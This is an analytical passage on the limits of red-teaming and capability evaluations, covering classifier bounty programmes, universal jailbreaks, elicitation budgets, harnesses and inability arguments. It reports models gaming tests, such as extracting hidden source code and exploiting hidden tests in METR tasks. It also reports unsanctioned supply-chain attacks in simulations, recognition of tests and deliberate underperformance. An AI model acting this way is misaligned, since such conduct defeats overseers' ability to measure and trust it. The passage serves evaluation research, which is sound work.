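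### A bounty programme and a public trial

Red-teamers testing Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers found no general failure in one long search, but found one in a later search. These classifiers are filters that screen users' messages to a Claude model and the model's replies, and block text that could help somebody make weapons of mass destruction. The red-teamers were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field.

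| | Bounty programme | Public trial, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Forbidden questions | Ten | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| People who got all of them answered | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

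The public trial figures and the number of active bounty participants come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The other bounty figures come from the paper of the same name by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who estimated the hours from usage logs. Bounty participants could earn up to $15,000.

Sharma and colleagues traced an apparent universal jailbreak in one bounty report to a mistake in the surrounding software, which had let participants receive some text after a classifier had flagged it. The report therefore refuted the claim that the system as a whole withholds forbidden answers, but not the claim that the classifiers recognize them.

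The public trial did not prove the bounty's clean result wrong, because the two searches differed in more than their length. They used different questions, and the bounty tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic improved the prototype before the trial. In the trial, an automatic grader made the search more powerful by telling participants how well they were doing. A real attacker would have no such help and could check instructions for a weapon only by trying to follow them. The grader also made mistakes, and Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again.

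The trial shows that a clean record can be weak evidence that a system is secure. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, and the four successes came on the sixth and seventh. If Anthropic had ended the trial after five days, it could have reported a second clean result for a system in which somebody found a universal jailbreak within the next 48 hours.

A later case is clearer still, because both searches attacked the same system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer design with two stages of classifiers. Participants in a bounty programme made 569,000 queries and found five serious vulnerabilities, but no jailbreak that got answers to all the questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. A footnote adds that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial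 effort and automated tools, so the bounty, though large, missed jailbreaks that existed.

Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming on their final system without a universal jailbreak. That is fewer hours than the first bounty took. It may still have been a better search, since the attackers had learned from earlier rounds, but nobody has measured how likely either search was to find a universal jailbreak if one existed.

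Cunningham and colleagues also compare designs by the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. An older design had 13 in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand, and a newer one had 2 in 226,000, or 0.009 per thousand. These rates come from people who were trying to break the system, so they can't be used to predict anything about ordinary users. They are also weak evidence that the newer design is less vulnerable. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities in the newer one on average, and two or fewer about 21% of the time (treating the queries as independent). Jailbreaks that got the system to answer every question also took longer to find on the newer design. The four on the older design took an average of 27 hours, and the only one on the newer design took 100.

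### Searches in 2026

AISI's red-teamers have been quicker. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test of GPT-5.5. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI designed those simulations, and the comparison doesn't show how often Astra does this in ordinary work.

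Access, as well as skill, probably helped AISI work quickly. In an earlier collaboration on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. Testers with this access are more likely to find a failure if one exists, so if they found none, that would be stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same result from outsiders.

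When they find no failure, some testers now report how much attack spending that result covers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to make them reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000. The costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

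OpenAI's system card for Astra is unusually clear about what a clean result does not show. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI expanded the alignment section to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI asks readers to weigh the clean results alongside the remaining failures, the signs that Astra can recognize a test, and the limits of its monitoring. The statement is right, but it would be more useful with an estimate of how likely the tests were to catch a failure.

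### What a repair proves

After red-teaming finds a failure, the developer usually changes the system so that the attack stops working. If S is the old set of traces and S′ the new one, the repair at best ensures that S′ excludes the recorded counterexample and others like it. The prohibition requires that no trace in S′ contain the act, and whether that is true remains as open a question as it was for S before anyone found the first flaw. The repair may also add new failures, since retraining a model can change its replies to prompts unrelated to the attack.

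OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI found a failure in six hours, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how well the final version held up. The earlier failure doesn't refute the claim that the final version is secure, and no search by AISI supports that claim.

A repair may not fully remove the failure it targets. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*. Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model after the US government imposed export controls, then brought it back with a classifier that the company says blocks the exploit in over 99% of cases. A user who keeps trying may therefore still get through. That figure also applies only to this one exploit.

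Only a new search of the repaired system can provide evidence that a repair has achieved more than this. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing on Astra, which can show that old flaws have come back, and it uses its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. Half of the prompts in its fixed test come from an attacker whose prompts it had not used in training. These prompts would probably expose a model that resisted only the attacks it had trained on. But OpenAI chose that attacker too, and outsiders may think of attacks that none of its attackers would try.

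Repairs that make a model refuse more can also block allowed responses, so anyone who tests a repair should rerun the tests for needless refusal too.

### False reassurance or a higher price

Critics think red-teaming reassures people more than it informs them. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and the research literature and concluded that companies and regulators had not agreed on what the term means. They say red-teaming may be a useful umbrella idea, but that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes it as a small part of the tools developers need and criticizes AI red teams for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

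How testers define failure can also falsely reassure people. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty was only for a universal jailbreak. He thought a strategy that worked on some of the ten questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The bounty did turn up such cases, and Sharma and colleagues say that participants extracted some harmful information. This refuted the claim that the guarded model never gives harmful information, but left open the weaker claim that no single strategy works for nearly every question.

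Sharma and colleagues care most about the weaker claim because an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many correct, detailed answers and cannot tell which ones are wrong. A few scattered successes would not help them much. This is a fair argument about weapons, but "no universal jailbreak" still does not mean "no harmful answers". The argument also does not apply to a rule like the shop's, because leaking a single address is already harmful.

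Robustness can also differ widely between topics. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies pointed out that such a model can look very robust in its system card and still embarrass its developer on social media soon after release.

Practitioners reply that they never promised a proof. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledges scepticism about current red-teaming and responds with lessons from Microsoft's own cases. Anthropic says its classifiers may not stop every universal jailbreak, but believes the remaining ones take far more effort to discover. AISI's measurements support the view that this effort can grow quickly. Two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 in the expert work needed to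 jailbreak them for certain requests. Fewer people will manage a seven-hour attack than a ten-minute one, and a developer who monitors its traffic has more time to notice the longer attack.

This is the best argument for red-teaming, but claims about how much time or money an attack takes have the same asymmetry as claims about failure. AISI's finding proves that six hours can be enough to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, but not that six hours are necessary, since another team might have needed only one. Likewise, FAR.AI's $14,000 figure is for the attacks it ran, and there may be a cheaper attack it did not think of. An attack can also take far less time and money after the first success, because people who copy a published jailbreak do not have to repeat the search.

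The claim that red-teaming helps to rank risks is better supported, because it concerns failures already demonstrated. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a common method for grading the severity of jailbreaks that bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards. A developer that has found ten such jailbreaks and has time to fix three this month can use the grades to choose which three. The ranking will still omit any failures the red team missed, however severe.

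## What capability evaluations show about what a model can do

While red teams look for forbidden acts, testers who run a *capability evaluation* try to find out whether a model can do a task at all, even if no product allows it to. They may change almost anything, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and, through further training, the model itself. These changes are all forms of *elicitation*.

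### A claim with a budget

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the model inside its assistant can translate a complaint from Welsh into English. The claim to test is

there is an elicitation e within budget b such that the model, run with e, translates the complaint correctly.

Each elicitation creates a different system with its own set of traces, so the tester can look for one good trace in many systems. A correct translation in any of them is a witness. It sets a *lower bound* on the model's ability, because the model can do at least this much. A wrong translation counts only against the elicitation that produced it. To set an *upper bound*, the tester would have to show that every elicitation within the budget fails.

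A useful claim that a model can do a task sets a limit, such as 100 attempts, 300 dollars or a week of an engineer's time. Without a limit, the claim is true of almost any model and any task. A model that picks its tokens at random would eventually produce a correct translation, and somebody could teach a model Welsh with enough further training.

Eliciting a capability can include giving the model reference books. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook on AI safety, describes how Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini on Kalamang, a language with about 100 speakers that was probably absent from the model's training data. When the researchers put a grammar book and a dictionary into the prompt, Gemini could translate from Kalamang into English. A test without the books would probably have recorded a failure, which would have been accurate but would not have shown what Gemini can do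 with them.

Sometimes a tester can reveal a capability just by asking for it. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three models and found none in which a problem was solved by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. When he asked the same models for examples of such solutions, they gave them in 75 of 90 trials. The study is small, he judged all the outputs himself, and listing examples is easier than building a story around one. Still, someone who read only the 300 ordinary outputs might have concluded that the models could not describe such solutions.

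### A hundred tries

Repeated attempts are the simplest form of elicitation. If a model solves a task 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99^n.

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. Testing the same model on the same task, a tester who tries once will almost certainly record a failure, while one who tries 500 times will almost certainly record a success.

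The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki designed a research problem to be too hard for current AI. According to the blog Garry's List, the research organization Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on it 11 times, and only the last run succeeded. After the ten failures, a tester could have ruled out success rates above 26% with 95% confidence, but the true rate may well have been around 10%.

Success rates on hard problems are often high enough that a few attempts can produce a solution. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports four attempts at an open problem by each of several models. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 succeeded twice each. If Opus 4.6 has a one-in-four chance per attempt, it would fail all four attempts 32% of the time, and Epoch AI would then have reported that it did not solve the problem.

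Whether a 1% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can recognize a success. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can discard 99 bad programs and keep the good one. The shop's owner, who doesn't read Welsh, gains nothing from one correct translation among 99 wrong ones. The same applies to dangerous abilities. An attacker can test 100 ways of breaking into a copy of a computer system much more easily than 100 recipes for a poison.

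### One benchmark under two harnesses

More attempts don't help much if something else about the test limits the model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with a human baseline. A *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test, shows the model each game and carries out its moves.

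ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra in two harnesses, with different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model has to choose which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to rely on its notes.

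| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Someone who had seen only the middle column might have taken 62.7% for the limit of Astra's ability, even after trying several reasoning settings and spending up to $49,791 on a single run. The better harness reached 99.9% and was cheaper, so a large budget does not show that an elicitation was good.

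OpenAI had found the same weakness in July, with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also could no longer see its oldest moves. With both problems fixed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same thing.

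The two harnesses also led to a false comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second score came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits it did too. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the gap is still large.

Two lower bounds from different elicitations generally do not show which model is more capable, because the lower score may come from worse elicitation. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare developers because a shared harness removes one source of unfairness. But a shared harness can still suit one model better than another, so Astra's best valid score is the one to use for judging what it can do. A comparison between models should also include scores obtained under the same conditions.

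### Open problems at 300 dollars each

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The announcement is unusually clear about the budget, which is one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

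Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and its total rose to five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
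| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two problems from the official run, 74 and 126, every time. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so none of those runs would have finished within the official limit. The official score and the total of five are both correct, but the score measures what Astra does in one attempt for $300, while the total counts what it solved in a search that cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the official run.

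Astra also failed all 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems, most of which it tried two to five times. This is weak evidence about any single problem. Five independent failures let a tester reject success rates above 45% with 95% confidence, and two failures rule out only rates above 78%.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The 17 solutions show that people or AI systems could solve these problems, but not that Astra could have solved them under Epoch AI's conditions.

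A failure on this benchmark may also be weak evidence about a model's mathematical ability, because the model has to write its proof in Lean as well as find it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof used a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model could therefore find such a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

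The benchmark also records failed attempts, which announcements of AI discoveries usually leave out. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about this bias. One valid proof shows that a model can solve a problem, no matter how many failed attempts its developer keeps secret. But estimating the cost of the next proof requires knowing about the failures.

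### The 554th problem

In August 2025, a paper drew a broad conclusion from single attempts. Frieder and Hart (2025), in *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, gave 16 models a problem in group theory, a branch of algebra. The model has to show that if two elements x and y generate a group and satisfy

xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y,

then both are the identity, the group's counterpart of the number 1. A short solution had been online since 2017, and 60 visitors to the website had reported solving the problem. None of the 16 models produced a valid proof. Some made algebra errors and others used theorems that did not apply.

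Frieder and Hart concluded that no existing off-the-shelf model could readily solve the problem. They defend giving each model only one attempt by saying they wanted to know what an ordinary user would experience. They argue that such a user needs a correct answer most of the time, and that a system that picks the best of many answers is a different system.

The question is a reasonable choice, but one attempt per model provides little evidence about the answer. A model that solves the problem 60% of the time will fail a single attempt 40% of the time. The 16 failures together are more informative, because 16 models with a 60% success rate would almost never all fail. But if each had a 10% success rate, all 16 would fail about 19% of the time. The results don't show that any model was unable to solve the problem, and Frieder and Hart acknowledge that further attempts might have produced better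 proofs.

A later paper, *No LLM Aced Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, covers 31 models from 2025 and 2026. It claims that no off-the-shelf model can "stably" solve the problem. Because this claim is about reliability, one correct proof would not refute it, though it would refute the claim that no model can solve the problem. The paper also reports that the problem was found by searching more than 300 group theory problems, few of which caused consistent failures across a selection of models. The result is therefore good evidence that such weak spots exist, but it does not show how models do on a typical problem.

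Frieder and Hart predicted that developers would soon adapt their models to the problem because of the attention it had received. If they are right, a later success could be hard to interpret, because a model that has seen a discussion of the solution in training may reproduce the proof without being able to find one like it.

### Successes that do not count

A success proves an ability only if the model achieved it in the way the claim requires. A model can succeed without having the ability if the answer leaked or if it cheated. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, had so much trouble with cheating that it published three different results for one model.

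METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

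| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting an exploit as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure can underrate a model that might have been able to do the task without cheating. Excluding the attempt is the most logical choice, because a cheating run does not show whether the model can do the task as intended. But these exclusions left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

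METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be sound, but it is a judgement about what is likely, not a measured upper bound. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

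A trace that is a false witness for one ability can be a true witness for another. The run in which the model extracted the source code doesn't show that it could write the program, but it does show that it can find and use hidden files, which is relevant to hacking risk. Similarly, a leaked proof that the model memorized is no evidence that it can do mathematics, but a weapon recipe is as dangerous when the model has memorized it as when the model worked it out itself.

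FrontierMath Erdős has defences against both kinds of false witness. A model cannot copy a complete solution to a problem that nobody has solved. As solutions appear and enter later models' training data, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before a model's training ended. To prevent cheating, Adamczewski and Bloom keep the model and the proof checker in separate containers without network access. The checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the original statement from permitted axioms, so a model cannot pass by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. Somebody still has to check that each Lean statement matches what the mathematicians meant. An automated process wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and Bloom reviewed them.

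### Why failures set no upper bound

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but never upper bounds. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance, and further training, new tools or a new way of interacting with the model may let it succeed at a task it previously failed.

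Their main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. At first it exploited only 5% of them. A project called Naptime then gave it a better *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work. The same model then exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo was already old in 2025, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that changing the scaffold can still make a great difference.

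A model may learn missing skills from its prompt, as Gemini did with Kalamang. Suppose a dangerous task has five parts and a model narrowly fails each one in separate tests. The model may look safe, but a user who supplies a textbook could improve its performance on all five at once.

The argument has the same structure as the proof that logs cannot refute the claim that an option is open, with failed elicitations in place of conversations without a refund. Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that a failed evaluation is not on its own strong evidence that the ability is missing. Whether it is strong evidence depends on the evaluation's detection power. One careless prompt has little, while a month of work by experts who have succeeded with similar models may have a lot. Replies to Barnett and Thiergart therefore have to show either that an evaluation had enough power or that a decision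 does not require an upper bound on everything the model can do.

### Arguing from failure anyway

A developer can leave a *safety margin* by deciding in advance to act when a model shows an easier ability that is expected to come before the dangerous one. If the model cannot yet write simple attack code, for example, the developer assumes that it is some way from being able to attack a bank. Barnett and Thiergart say that the early safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind include this "safety buffer", but they object that nobody knows how large the gap between the two abilities is. The dangerous ability could arrive between two evaluations, or at the same time as the easier one.

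A margin also has to allow for poor elicitation. Suppose a developer believes safeguards are needed once a model can exploit half of the flaws in a test, and adds them at 25% to be safe. GPT-4 Turbo's first score of 5% would have fallen well below that threshold, even though the model could already exploit 71% with the right scaffold. A margin still helps, but its size should reflect how much better elicitation has raised scores in the past.

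Another reply is that testers only need to be better at drawing out the model's capabilities than the people who might misuse it. An amateur with limited time and equipment cannot try every possible method. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Developers can give testers advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. If testers with these advantages cannot get dangerous help from the model, an amateur with ordinary access probably cannot either.

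This works less well against a state with large resources and secret expertise, and testers lose most of their advantage if somebody steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. It can also go out of date, because users may discover a better scaffold a year after the evaluation. Barnett and Thiergart think the comparison with human attackers doesn't apply at all to models that act on their own, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester brought out. A model could also fail a test on purpose. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no test of behaviour alone can distinguish a weaker model from an exact imitation of it.

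*Fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of the task, can make a failure more informative. If the shop trains its model on 1,000 Welsh complaints with correct translations and the model still fails on new ones, the failure can no longer plausibly be blamed on an unlucky choice of prompt. If the model succeeds, the shop cannot tell whether training brought out a hidden ability or taught a new one. This doesn't matter for the claim with a budget, because anyone who has the budget for the same training can get the translations.

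Fine-tuning needs examples, and Barnett and Thiergart note that none exist for abilities humans lack, such as finding a kind of security flaw that nobody has thought of. CeSIA adds that testers would find it hard to fine-tune models for the full range of dangerous abilities.

Researchers can also test an elicitation method on an ability they know a model has. They train the model to show the ability only when the prompt contains a password, then measure how much of it the method recovers without the password. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems with the password and 10% without it. If the method raises the second figure to 66%, it has recovered 56 of the 70 missing percentage points, or 80% of the gap. According to CeSIA, Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning is a promising way to bring out hidden abilities.

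Like the flaws that researchers plant to test auditors, a locked ability may be easier to find than a natural one, because the researchers know it exists and have examples of success. GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with ARC-AGI-3 had nothing to do with a lock, and a tester who had recovered every locked ability in a laboratory could still have used a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. Still, the studies let testers measure how much of a known ability a method recovers, which they would otherwise have to guess. If a method recovers only a small part, finding nothing in a new model provides little reassurance.

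### Inability arguments and "cannot rule out"

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an *inability argument*, the developer claims that a model is safe because it cannot do enough to cause the harm in question. Testers usually cannot try the harmful act itself, so they use *proxy tasks*, such as questions about laboratory work in place of making a virus. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions that such an argument needs:

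1. The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks could not do the dangerous task.
3. The testers have brought out the model's full ability on the proxy tasks, or at least as much of it as an attacker could.

If all three hold and the model fails the proxy tasks, the conclusion follows. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They doubt that anyone can currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that act on their own.

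If the model passes the proxy tasks, the inability argument fails, but this doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. A model can answer questions about viruses correctly and still be of little use to someone without a laboratory or practical skill. The developer then has to decide what to do without proof either way.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons such as pandemic viruses. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the protections as a precaution because, it wrote, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

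Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight AI developers and largely agreed with the decision. They regard a poor benchmark result as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but models were scoring close to the maximum on most of the benchmarks. Models still had room to improve on one difficult test of practical virology, but they had already overtaken experts, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Good results are much harder to interpret, since the benchmarks do not test manual skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that it was plausible that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that the evaluations were not strong evidence of this.

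A developer that adds safeguards only after somebody has demonstrated a dangerous ability will add fewer if testing is careless. If the rule is instead to add safeguards unless tests rule the ability out, careless testing leads to more of them, so the developer has a reason to test well. No test can strictly rule out an ability, so this second rule, applied literally, would require the strongest protections for every model. The developer therefore has to decide how much evidence of inability is enough. If it asks for too much, models that pose no danger will refuse requests from harmless users.

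OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level, and it began a limited release two days later. If OpenAI had tightened its controls only after stating that Astra had reached the critical level, work on the model could have continued under the old controls for another 25 days.
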